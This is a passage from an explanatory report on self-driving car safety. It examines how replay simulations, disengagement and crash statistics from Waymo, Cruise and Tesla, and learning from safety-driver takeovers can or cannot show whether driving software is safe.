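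Running more simulations doesn't help if the model of human behavior is wrong, and even official models can be wrong. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested two models from a United Nations regulation that applies in Europe. Both are supposed to represent a "competent and careful" driver, and regulators can use them to decide which crashes a human could have prevented. The researchers took 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in and the driver had braked. They removed the braking, kept the car at a constant speed and simulated how each model would respond.

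One model braked later than the real drivers in 79% of the cases where it braked, with a median delay of half a second, and it crashed three times. It starts to react only when the other car has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and then always waits 1.15 seconds, however fast the other car is moving. The second model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the drivers and once reacted to a car two lanes away.

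None of the real drivers crashed in these events. This is probably only slightly due to the researchers selecting near-crashes, since just three of the 685 cut-ins they started from were crashes. The drivers were also younger than average, so a model of a competent and careful driver ought to have done at least as well.

Braking about a second earlier or later can easily determine whether a replay lasting a few seconds ends in contact. Waymo's models differ from those in the regulation, and they do respond to how a situation develops. But they are proprietary, so outsiders can't run the same test on them.

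Newer projects try to capture more of the variety in human driving. BERTHA, an EU project described in Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026), has built driver models to do this. Another approach is to train software on recordings of road users. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) reports on a competition for such simulated road users, in which many entries included components that minimise collisions. The organisers suspected that their data contained few collisions or that their scoring had limitations. This is a serious concern for replay, because simulated road users that avoid crashes too well will make almost any takeover look unnecessary.

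### Simulators that generate the whole scene

The recorded sensor data also become less useful after the takeover. The cameras recorded the path the human drove, so the footage matches the simulated car's view less closely as its path diverges from the human's. A driving world model, a neural network that generates video of what a car would see if it took a given action, could supply the missing footage. Waymo has demonstrated one that simulates a past drive along a different route.

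Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that such models usually answer the wrong question. They distinguish between two probabilities:

direct prediction = p(future | history, new action)

counterfactual = p(future under the new action | history, what actually happened next)

Suppose a car pulls out of a side street just after the safety driver takes over, and nothing in the video from before the takeover shows it coming. A world model given only that video may generate a realistic scene in which the car never appears, making the takeover look unnecessary.

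The researchers measured the problem in a simulator that could run the same scene again with a different action. In 186 cases, they scored how well two publicly available world models preserved the event, on a scale where 0 means the video matches a scene without the event and 1 means it matches the true outcome. The models scored 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers also transferred what the camera had later recorded into the new viewpoint, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 without any retraining.

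The test covers only the first second after the action changes, and the other vehicles follow a script, so it doesn't show how well a model predicts people's reactions. It also doesn't include Waymo's world model. Waymo's 2020 method mostly avoids the problem because it starts from the recorded movements of other road users. But once it simulates a road user with a model of human behavior, it stops using that person's recorded movements.

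Exact reruns can be hard to guarantee even in a full simulation. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset for training prediction models, replays the same simulated route with a different intervention each time. Each intervention lasts 2.5 seconds, and then an expert driving program takes over. The paper calls the results "matched" rather than exact counterfactuals.

### Takeovers that prevent no collision

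Even a perfect simulator would not settle what counts as a failure. Suppose that in the pedestrian example the driver behind would have braked in time. The replay ends without contact, so the takeover counts as needless. But the safety driver may have taken over so that the driver behind would not have to brake. Testing only for contact leaves out that reason, along with rudeness, traffic violations, blocked junctions and near misses.

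Near misses are the most worrying omission. When Olleja and colleagues simulated their 38 near-crashes with no reaction from the driver, 14 ended without contact. By Waymo's test, the drivers in those 14 cases, more than a third of the total, would have braked needlessly. Few people would accept a driver who did nothing in such situations and relied on the other car to clear the lane in time.

A graded scale would catch many of these cases. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) sorts simulated encounters by the shortest time to collision they reach. Zero is a crash, anything up to 0.5 seconds is a near-crash, and longer times fall into less serious classes. The study simulates scenarios based on crashes, but a company could grade its replayed takeovers in the same way. It would then have to decide how short a time is too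 short, which may differ between a motorway and a car park.

Slow driving can also be harmful. In all three contacts with a pedestrian or cyclist in the Phoenix data, Waymo's car had just stopped, possibly in a way the other person didn't expect. In five other contacts, Waymo's car slowed or waited during a turn, and a driver behind reacted too late and hit it. Hesitation that leads to no contact in one replay could therefore lead to a collision when the driver behind is less attentive.

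Waymo now assesses much more than whether contact would have occurred. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether to release new software. The estimate of collision risk now combines real and simulated collisions with near-collisions. Separate criteria cover obeying the rules of the road, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and "impeded progress", which includes improper stops, slowing and delays to other vehicles. These criteria address most of what a contact test leaves out, though discomfort and discourtesy don't fit neatly under any of them.

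The paper does not give the targets the software must meet. Waymo's staff set those targets, evaluate the results and approve the release. A separate safety team and a further reviewer check the reasoning, but they also work for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo compares its predictions with what happens after release. If Waymo published those comparisons, outsiders would learn more about the simulator than they could from any description of how it works.

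Setting the targets is also difficult. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes to score simulated driving on ten qualities, including anticipation, patience and communication. Some are fairly easy to measure, for example by how quickly the system detects an event. But the thresholds for a passing score would have to come from data on optimal driving, so someone must first decide whose driving is optimal. For the car that slows for a pedestrian, that person would have to decide how many seconds of delay to a following driver are acceptable for a little extra caution.

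## Whether takeover rates predict crashes

Takeover rates would be useful, even as a crude measure, if cars that needed fewer takeovers later crashed less. But the relation we should expect between takeovers and crashes depends on whether a safety driver is still in the car when the crashes happen.

In the earlier model, the cautious driver took over about eight times as often as the relaxed one but missed only a tenth as many failures. If crashes come from missed failures, the cautious driver's car crashes less despite having more takeovers. But if two different cars had the same driver, the car that failed more often would have more takeovers and more crashes. Data from supervised testing mix these two effects. A cleaner test would compare takeover rates in supervised testing with the crash rate of the same software when it runs without a safety driver.

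A takeover can contribute to a crash. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype that was yielding to a pedestrian at an intersection but had not stopped. The safety driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind the prototype rear-ended it.

### Counts that grow with mileage

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports to California, which covered 460,097 autonomous miles and ten accidents between September 2014 and November 2015. They compared each company's monthly accidents with its monthly miles and found a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Google's project, now Waymo, accounted for 92% of the miles and nine of the accidents. For Google's 15 months alone the correlation was 0.49, and chance would produce one that strong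 about 6% of the time. The running totals of accidents and miles correlated at 0.98, but running totals can only rise, so almost any two will correlate strongly.

These coefficients relate accidents to mileage, not to takeovers. But takeovers also accumulate with mileage, so takeover and crash counts can correlate even if neither rate predicts the other. Suppose a company's takeovers per mile and crashes per mile are constant and unrelated. If it drives 20,000 miles in one month and 80,000 in another, it should expect four times as many takeovers and crashes in the second month.

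Dividing by miles avoids this trap. Banerjee and colleagues collected 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents from reports up to November 2016, and their totals give these rates for five companies:

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 24 | 1 | 18 |
| Cruise | 10,015 | 28 | 14 | 140 |
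| Delphi | 19,751 | 29 | 1 | 5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 564 | 0 | 0 |

Disengagement and accident rates are nearly proportional for Waymo and Cruise, but not once other companies are included. Cruise had 65 times Waymo's disengagement rate and 59 times its accident rate. Delphi disengaged as often as Cruise but had one accident in twice the distance. At Cruise's ratio of one accident for every 20 disengagements, Mercedes-Benz would have had about 67 accidents, but the dataset contains none.

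The ratio of disengagements to accidents is no more stable across datasets. Banerjee and colleagues found one accident per 127 disengagements, and a study that Ward summarises found one per 178. *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* counted 124 crashes against the 159,840 disengagements it started with, or one per 1,289. Two companies that reported every human intervention supplied most of those disengagements, so the higher ratio reflects their reporting rather than a tenfold improvement in the cars over two years.

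Rates can also be misleading when researchers pool data from very different companies. Dixit and colleagues found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73, and they attribute this to drivers losing trust after seeing the system fail. But only Google and Mercedes-Benz had reported the two types separately, and Mercedes-Benz had hundreds of times as many of each per mile as Google. That difference alone could produce a high correlation, even if seeing failures had no effect on drivers' trust.

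Comparing one company with itself over time removes the differences between companies. Between Waymo's first two reports, its disengagement rate fell by 75%, while its accidents rose from 9 to 16, or from 2.1 to 2.5 per 100,000 miles. With so few accidents, the true change in the accident rate could be anything from a halving to a tripling. Even so, a 75% fall would have meant only three or four accidents in the second period. The mismatch is not very surprising, because driver takeovers fell by only 19%, and the accident figures are compatible with a fall of that size.

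The crashes are also a poor measure of how well the software drives. *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) covers 259 crashes in California from October 2014 to June 2020. The other party was at fault in 229, and the test car was both driving itself and at fault in only two. A person was driving the test car in more than a hundred, so dividing all the crashes by autonomous miles overstates the software's crash rate.

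The same study offers two explanations for why automatic disengagements declined with experience while manual ones stayed frequent. The software may have improved, or experienced drivers may have learned to anticipate its failures and take over before the car could detect them. In the second case, automatic disengagements would fall even if the car had not improved. The study recommends that companies file camera and sensor data for critical events, and that the state record the cause of any disengagement that precedes a crash. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether the same problems cause disengagements and crashes.

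### Cruise before October 2023

Cruise's reported disengagement rate improved for years before its driverless service collapsed. In 2019 it reported one disengagement every 12,200 miles. In 2020 it reported one every 28,520 miles, with none in the last three months of the year, according to a Cruise blog post that The Robot Report quoted. In 2022 it reported nine in about 863,000 miles, or about one every 96,000 miles.

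Cruise's record was even better in its last filing, with no disengagements from December 2022 to November 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Its cars drove 583,624 test miles with a safety driver in that period and 2,064,728 without one. Taken at face value, having no disengagements over the supervised miles rules out a rate above about one per 195,000 miles. Waymo reported one every 17,311 miles, so Cruise's rate appeared to be at least eleven times lower.

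In October 2023, during that same reporting year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits that month, and Cruise stopped running driverless cars.

The 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counts 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Two of the 41 caused serious injuries. The researchers judged that the Cruise car was the main contributor to six of the crashes and possibly to three more.

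Nobody outside Cruise can calculate a reliable crash rate from these 41 crashes, because the driverless test miles leave out any miles that Cruise drove under a deployment permit or outside California. Thirty-two of the crashes happened in the San Francisco area, where human drivers had 2.72 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2023. To match that rate, Cruise's cars would have had to drive about 12 million driverless miles there, nearly six times the driverless test miles Cruise reported for its last year. This suggests that its cars were not safer than human drivers, though the human rate covers the whole urban area, and Cruise may have driven on harder streets.

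The dragging also shows a kind of failure that takeovers are unlikely to reveal. To expose it, a test car would have to hit someone and the safety driver would then have to leave the software in control, but almost any driver would stop the car and keep it stopped. Even an accurate and complete record of takeovers could therefore have contained no warning that the software would drive on with a person underneath.

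### Waymo without a driver

*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), found a much better record for Waymo. It started with 1,692 crash records that companies had filed under a federal reporting order between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded those that happened off public roads or with the automation off, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car, which left 736.

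Companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They tried to ignore the car's expensive sensors and the company's famous name. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of the crashes, including the doubtful cases.

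Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where the estimate is based on 25 crashes and the plausible range is about 4% to 58%. In 2023, the year of Cruise's collapse, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 10% below the human rate, based on about six crashes. In Austin it was slightly above the human rate, based on only two crashes.

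The main weakness is that the researchers had to judge which crashes people would report. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the crash reports, and found them for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those they had left out. If that 16% applied to Waymo's driverless cars, it would add about 49 crashes, and Waymo's crash rate would still be 44% below that of human drivers. The finding that Waymo's cars crashed less therefore seems reliable, but the exact percentage does not.

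The injury figure is harder to interpret because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the crashes also happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers excluded freeways for both groups but had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't adjust for the difference. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still do worse than a competent, attentive driver.

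### Why the two companies cannot settle the question

Cruise had the better takeover record, but Waymo seems to have had the better driverless record. This one pair is too little evidence to conclude that takeover rates predict nothing, or the opposite of what people expect. If the two rates were unrelated, the company with fewer takeovers would have more crashes in half of all such pairs. With five companies, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance only once in 120 times, so a perfect match would be evidence that the rates are related.

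Too few companies publish the mileage needed to rank them by crash rate. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Lin and colleagues add that companies differ in how much they can find out about their own crashes, which affects the crash counts too.

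The takeover rates of Cruise and Waymo also didn't measure the same thing, because each company decided what to report. Cruise's rate of zero may reflect how it defined a takeover more than how well its cars drove. The case is therefore good evidence that a low reported rate doesn't guarantee a safe driverless service, but weak evidence about what a well-defined takeover rate would predict.

Even good data would tend to understate the relation between takeover rates and crashes. A company removes the driver first on the streets where its software needs few takeovers, and keeps a driver where it needs many. The worst combinations of car and street therefore never produce driverless crashes, and the rest may be too similar to tell apart by takeover rate.

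Waymo could run a better test on its own software by comparing each version's takeover rate before release with its driverless crash rate afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the IIHS crash rate, it would need about 37 million driverless miles on each version. Waymo has driven enough miles in total for several such comparisons, but it would have to keep each version in use long enough to collect 37 million. Counting minor contacts as well would reduce the miles needed, but many of those contacts would be weak evidence about serious crashes.

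### What replaces takeovers after deployment

When a company removes the safety driver, its record of takeovers ends just as the software's failures start to matter more. In the model, h falls to zero, so the public is exposed to every failure. Needless takeovers also stop, but there is no longer a driver who could report that something went wrong.

Some of that information is still available from other sources. A driverless car that cannot decide what to do may ask a remote worker for advice, or stop and wait for someone to collect it. Like automatic disengagements, requests for help miss the errors that the car doesn't detect. A safety driver might have caught those errors before anyone got hurt, but now people learn of them from a crash, a complaint or a recording that someone happens to review.

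Some errors don't cause crashes. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS study leaves out cases where Waymo cars parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. A safety driver would probably have taken over in many of these cases. A car's crash rate can therefore look excellent even if the car does things that a competent human would not accept.

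The public data on remote workers are also poor. The federal reports use a single category for remote staff, whether they advise the car or steer it. In the IIHS sample, all the driverless Cruise cars were listed under that category and all the driverless Waymo cars under "none", although Waymo uses remote assistance too. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report the two roles separately, along with monthly mileage for driverless and supervised cars. California's new rules require companies to report other events instead of disengagements, but the record of takeovers still stops when cars no longer have a driver.

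### Owners, monitors and remote drivers at Tesla

Tesla's customers supervise far more automated driving than any test fleet does. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that can steer, brake and navigate on city streets and highways while the owner watches. Evidence about it comes from volunteers' intervention logs, Tesla's safety reports and federal crash reports, which measure different things.

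The volunteer logs come closest to a takeover rate, but owners choose whether to take part, where to drive and which interventions to call "critical". An owner who enjoys testing each new version may behave quite differently from one who just wants to get to work. "Critical" might mean that a crash was imminent, that the car was about to miss a red light, or that the owner was frightened. Apple's rate changed more than 1,700-fold when Apple counted only important disengagements, so a volunteer's idea of "critical" could easily affect the rate more than the difference between two software versions. Averaging across versions would also hide any change in the software.

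Tesla counts collisions in its reports. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Tesla promotes Full Self-Driving as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if that figure is exactly right, it describes the car and its owner together, because it reflects only the failures that the owner does not catch.

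Suppose that every failure an owner misses causes a major collision, and that the system has no other major collisions. If owners catch 98% of failures, like the cautious driver, the car alone would have 50 times as many collisions as it has with supervision, or about 5.6 times as many as human drivers. If owners catch only 80%, like the relaxed driver, it would have 44% fewer than human drivers. The same statistic is therefore consistent with a car that is dangerous without its owner and with one that is safer than human drivers. Tesla would have to show how many of the necessary takeovers its owners make to establish which is true.

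A change in the crash rate is ambiguous for the same reason. If the software fails half as often but owners miss twice the share of failures, the crash rate stays the same. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising Level 2 systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. Trained safety drivers may have a similar problem. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers' reaction times rose with cumulative miles at Waymo and Mercedes-Benz, but the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.11, so mileage explains less than 4% of the variation.

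The federal reports provide a rough check on Tesla's account. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026. Of these, 536 were on highways, up 160% from the same months of 2025, and 414 were elsewhere, up 186%. Over roughly the same period, the share of Full Self-Driving miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%, according to Tesla's reports. Motorhead concludes that crashes grew faster than miles and that harder city driving is part of the reason.

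The change in roads explains almost none of the increase. Dividing each crash count by the latest share of miles gives a crash rate only about 7% higher off the highway, so moving six percentage points of driving there would raise the overall rate by less than 1%. The 7% is doubtful because the crash counts cover Tesla's driver assistance in general, while the shares of miles are for Full Self-Driving alone. Highway crashes with Tesla's older assistance could make the highway crash rate look higher than it is for Full Self-Driving.

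Tesla's robotaxis come closer to a comparison with and without supervision. They began with company monitors in the front seat, whom Tesla started to remove on 22 January 2026. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without, but gives mileage only for the driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. So it is impossible to say how much the monitors helped.

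Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles. In the IIHS sample, driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes of any severity on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. The federal order has since stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents, which should lower Tesla's figure relative to Waymo's. Tesla's robotaxis therefore probably crashed more often than Waymo's had, though they drove in different places and years, and nobody has screened Tesla's reports in the same way.

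In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a remote employee was driving the car. Four of these were takeovers in the ordinary sense, because the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the employee took control. Tesla nevertheless reported all five with its system "verified engaged", and in two of the reports only the written description shows that a human was driving. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

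## Training driving systems on takeovers

A takeover log records what the car did beforehand, when the driver stepped in and what the driver did next. Developers can train software on all of this, but the log doesn't label which seconds show good driving and which show bad. Engineers have to add those labels based on what they think the takeover meant. They may treat the driver's actions as a correction to copy, the takeover only as a sign that something was going wrong, or the takeover as a choice between the outcome the software was heading toward and the one the driver brought about.

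### A correction to copy

The simplest way to train driving software is imitation. Engineers record people driving and train a neural network to do what the person did in each situation. This works as long as the car stays in situations like the recorded ones. But a small steering error may bring it closer to the kerb than any driver in the recordings went. The network has no examples from there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

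Luo, Dong and colleagues summarise the theory in *RLIF* (2023): under plain imitation, the total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive. To see why, suppose the software makes its first mistake with probability ε at each step, and in the worst case does everything wrong after that. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then roughly

εT² / 2

as long as εT is small. If ε is 0.001, a drive of 100 steps contains about 5 wrong ones and a drive of 200 steps about 19.

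In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, engineers let the software drive and ask an expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the software and repeat. Because the data now include situations that follow the software's own mistakes, one mistake need not lead to more. The error then grows with εT, which in the example means 0.1 wrong steps in 100 and 0.2 in 200. This assumes that a single mistake is easy to recover from, which isn't true of one that ends in a collision.

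DAgger is awkward to use in a car because the expert has to give the right steering angle without holding the wheel. In human-gated DAgger, from 2019, the software drives until the driver chooses to take over, and engineers add the driver's actions during the takeover to the training data. Safety drivers already work this way, so a test fleet produces this kind of data every day.

But this method ignores the seconds before the takeover. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) note that the software may learn to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. Software that copies this driver will also brake at the last moment, when it should have slowed down much earlier.

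### A judgement that something was going wrong

People can often spot a mistake that they could not correct well themselves, so several methods learn more from the driver's decision to step in than from what the driver does afterwards.

Expert intervention learning uses both. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes how it labels a drive. States in which nobody intervened are good. Bad states begin shortly before the expert steps in and end shortly before the expert hands control back. One can write the idea as constraints on a cost C(s, a), which the software learns for taking action a in situation s:

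C(s, a) ≤ B, if the software did a and nobody stepped in

C(s, a) > B, if the software did a shortly before a takeover

C(s, driver's action) ≤ C(s, any other action), during a takeover

B is the limit of what the driver will tolerate. Under the top constraint, an action the driver doesn't interrupt only has to be good enough, not the best available. This matches how safety drivers behave, since they let the car do many things they would have done differently.

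Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, needs only the timing of the takeover. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the software learns to drive in ways that avoid takeovers. The training data can also include the driver's actions, but the software does not have to copy them.

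Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF on simulated robots with simulated experts, who stepped in according to this rule:

probability of stepping in = β if Q(expert's action) > Q(software's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q is an estimate of how well things will go after an action, and δ is a takeover threshold. With β at 0.95, the expert misses 5% of the steps that call for a takeover and interrupts 5% of those that don't.

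RLIF helped most when the expert was good at noticing mistakes but bad at the task. In one task, a robotic hand turns a pen, and scores are scaled so that the best expert gets 100. With an expert who scored about 10, software trained on the expert's interventions scored 64 using RLIF and 29 using human-gated DAgger. With an expert who scored about 90, the results were 88 and 73. When a very good expert took over at random in 85% of the steps of a walking task, copying the expert did as well as RLIF (113 against 109). Trained safety drivers are presumably closer to the good experts than to the bad one, so RLIF's advantage may be smaller in cars.

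A real person also supervised a robot arm in two tasks. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a tight hole in every trial. In the other task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds. This shows that a robot can learn from when a person intervenes, at least when that person is watching only one slow arm.

Proxy value propagation, another method of this kind, labels the driver's action during a takeover +1 and the software action it replaced −1. Training then spreads these values to unlabeled situations, so an action that tends to lead to a −1 also gets a negative value.

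### A preference between two futures

A takeover also provides a comparison between what the software was about to do and what the driver did instead. Developers of chatbots train on similar pairs, in which a person has picked the better of two answers. A common form of the training loss is

loss = −log σ(k log π(driver's action) − k log π(software's action))

Here π is the probability that the software gives to an action in that situation, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and k is a constant. The loss falls when the software shifts probability from its own action to the driver's. Training the software only to copy the driver makes the driver's action more likely but doesn't specifically penalize the action that caused the takeover.

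*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that predicts where the car will be over the next second if the software keeps repeating its current action. The system shows this path to the driver, who takes over if it looks dangerous. The training method then assumes that the driver's correction would also have been better than the software's action at each of the next few predicted positions. One takeover therefore trains the software on dangerous positions that the car never reached.

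Cai and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with five students, who had driving licences and used a game controller. They also used a simulated driver, a neural network that stepped in when the car was predicted to crash, leave the road or drive too slowly. Each method in the table trained on 10,000 steps of driving. Intervention weighted regression is a form of copying that gives takeovers extra weight. "Success" is the share of unfamiliar test routes that the software completed alone.

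| Method | Simulated driver in control | Success | Students in control | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention weighted regression | 27% of steps | 33% | 52% of steps | 23% |
| Expert intervention learning | 39% | 11% | 69% | 1% |
| Proxy value propagation | 25% | 56% | 49% | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | 18% | 81% | 29% | 76% |

Predictive preference learning did best and needed the least help, about 2,900 steps of student driving. Plain imitation of 20,000 steps of student driving completed no routes. The other rows come from researchers testing rivals to their own method, so the 1% for expert intervention learning may not reflect how well it works in general. Expert intervention learning succeeded 53% of the time with a simulated robot arm that wiped a table, close to the 58% for proxy value propagation.

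The difference between the students and the simulated driver may matter more than the ranking of the methods. The students drove better, completing 95% of routes against 83% for the simulated driver, a neural network. They also spent much more time in control. Yet every method produced worse software when it learned from the students. Most research on cars uses simulated drivers, so its results probably overstate how well these methods would work with people.

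In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based program as the safety driver. It knew the exact position of everything in the simulation, and it took over for two seconds whenever it foresaw a collision or its steering differed too much from the software's. The software was an end-to-end system, a single neural network that turns camera images into driving. The researchers trained it first to copy the program's driving during takeovers, then to prefer that driving to its own. After four rounds, with about 27,000 samples of takeover data, the share of test routes it completed on time and without violations rose from 25% to 41%.

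Liu and colleagues also tried each kind of training alone. Copying alone raised the share of completed routes from 25% to 30%, preferences alone raised it to 33%, and both together raised it to 35%. With 220 test routes, these results differ by only a few routes each, so they are weak evidence that preferences work better than copying. Liu and colleagues argue that the software needs some copying first, because it can't learn to prefer a manoeuvre it rarely produces.

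The ablations by Cai and colleagues support this more strongly. With the simulated driver, their method completed 81% of routes, but only 42% when it copied the driver without using preferences and 4% when it used preferences without copying. Replacing the software's rejected actions with random ones cut success to 38%. Training therefore works better with the exact action the driver rejected, which a developer can use only if the car records what the software was planning.

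### One takeover, second by second

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the software fails to brake. The safety driver takes control two seconds after the car should have started braking and returns it to the software four seconds later. The table counts time from the takeover, so the mistake begins at −2 seconds. In the table, "shortly before" is assumed to mean one second for expert intervention learning.

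| Method | Before −2 s (good driving) | −2 s to 0 (software fails to brake) | 0 to +4 s (driver in control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | No label | No label | Copy the driver |
| Expert intervention learning | Good enough | Good enough until −1 s, then bad | Driver's action is best |
| RLIF | 0 | 0, then −1 on the last step | 0 |
| Proxy value propagation | No direct label | No direct label | Driver +1, software −1 |
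| Predictive preference learning | No label | No label | Driver's action preferred, now and at the next few predicted positions |

None of these methods correctly labels the moment when the software should have braked. Expert intervention learning labels the first second of the mistake as good driving. A two-second window would fix that in this case, but if the driver had reacted in half a second, it would label a second and a half of good driving as bad. Because reaction times vary, any fixed window will be wrong for many takeovers.

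RLIF can penalize earlier actions too, because an action that tends to lead to a penalty loses value. If each tenth of a second discounts the penalty by 1%, the action at −2 seconds receives about 83% of it, and the action at −10 seconds, when the pedestrian was still on the pavement, receives 37%. To learn which action caused the takeover, the software needs other drives in which it braked at −2 seconds and nobody took over. Pronovost and colleagues tested this weakness by delaying simulated interventions by a fixed number of steps, and RLIF performed worse.

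Predictive preference learning tries to shorten the delay by showing the driver the danger in advance. Its labels extend forward from the takeover but soon become unreliable, because the right correction at one moment may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues got the best results when they extended each preference over four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

Another solution is to teach the software to anticipate danger. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that describes its next action in words before it drives. There is no driver's action to copy in the second before a takeover, so they trained the model to produce a warning for that second, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. The takeovers came from the same rule-based program that Liu and colleagues used. In the first round of training, the warnings raised the average time to collision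 from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds, while the overall driving score hardly changed (86.7 to 87.3 out of 100). After three rounds of the full method, each with about 50,000 samples, the score had risen from 84.8 to 89.7.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address delay using 11,162 real takeovers, recorded by production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai while drivers or safety testers supervised. Each recording covers 30 seconds on either side of the takeover. They treat the six seconds before the takeover as suspect and create copies of the driver's correction that start 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds earlier. In the pedestrian example, the copy that starts two seconds earlier brakes when the car should have.

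Moving the driver's corrective turn earlier sometimes takes the car off the road, so Ren and colleagues trained a second network to score the shifted corrections, along with the software's own alternative plans and variations on them. The recorded driving stays in the training data unless another option scores clearly higher. In the suspect six seconds, another option replaced it about a third of the time.

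The software was tested in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers. The original version got through 70.9% of them without hitting a road user, an obstacle or a kerb. Software that copied the recorded driving got through 75.3%, or 26 more scenes than the original, and software trained on the revised driving got through 81.6%, or 63 more. In scenes where another car cut in, the software that copied the recorded driving did slightly worse than the original (208 successes against 213), though chance could explain a gap that small.

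Most of the benefit seems to come from the largest shifts. When Ren and colleagues moved the corrections by at most 0.5 seconds, the software passed 75.3% of scenes. The pass rate rose to 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and to 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. This suggests that many of the drivers stepped in about two seconds later than would have been most useful, although a wider choice of corrections may have helped in other ways. The simulated traffic also follows its recorded movements and can't react to the car. Waymo tries to solve this problem in its replays by using models of human drivers.

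### When nobody steps in

Expert intervention learning and RLIF both treat the absence of a takeover as approval of what the software did. But the safety driver may have been looking away from the road, as the operator in Tempe often was. The training data would then count the software's behavior in those moments as good enough.

When a safety driver doesn't take over, how strongly this suggests that the system drove correctly depends on the driver. In the model of the cautious and the relaxed driver, only 2.4% of the situations that might worry a driver were failures. If the cautious driver lets one of these situations pass, the chance that it was a failure drops to 0.07%. If the relaxed driver lets it pass, the chance drops to 0.5%. If the driver is looking at a phone, the chance stays at 2.4%, because that driver would have let anything pass. A takeover is stronger evidence of a failure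 when the relaxed driver makes it, because half of the relaxed driver's takeovers were necessary but few of the cautious driver's were.

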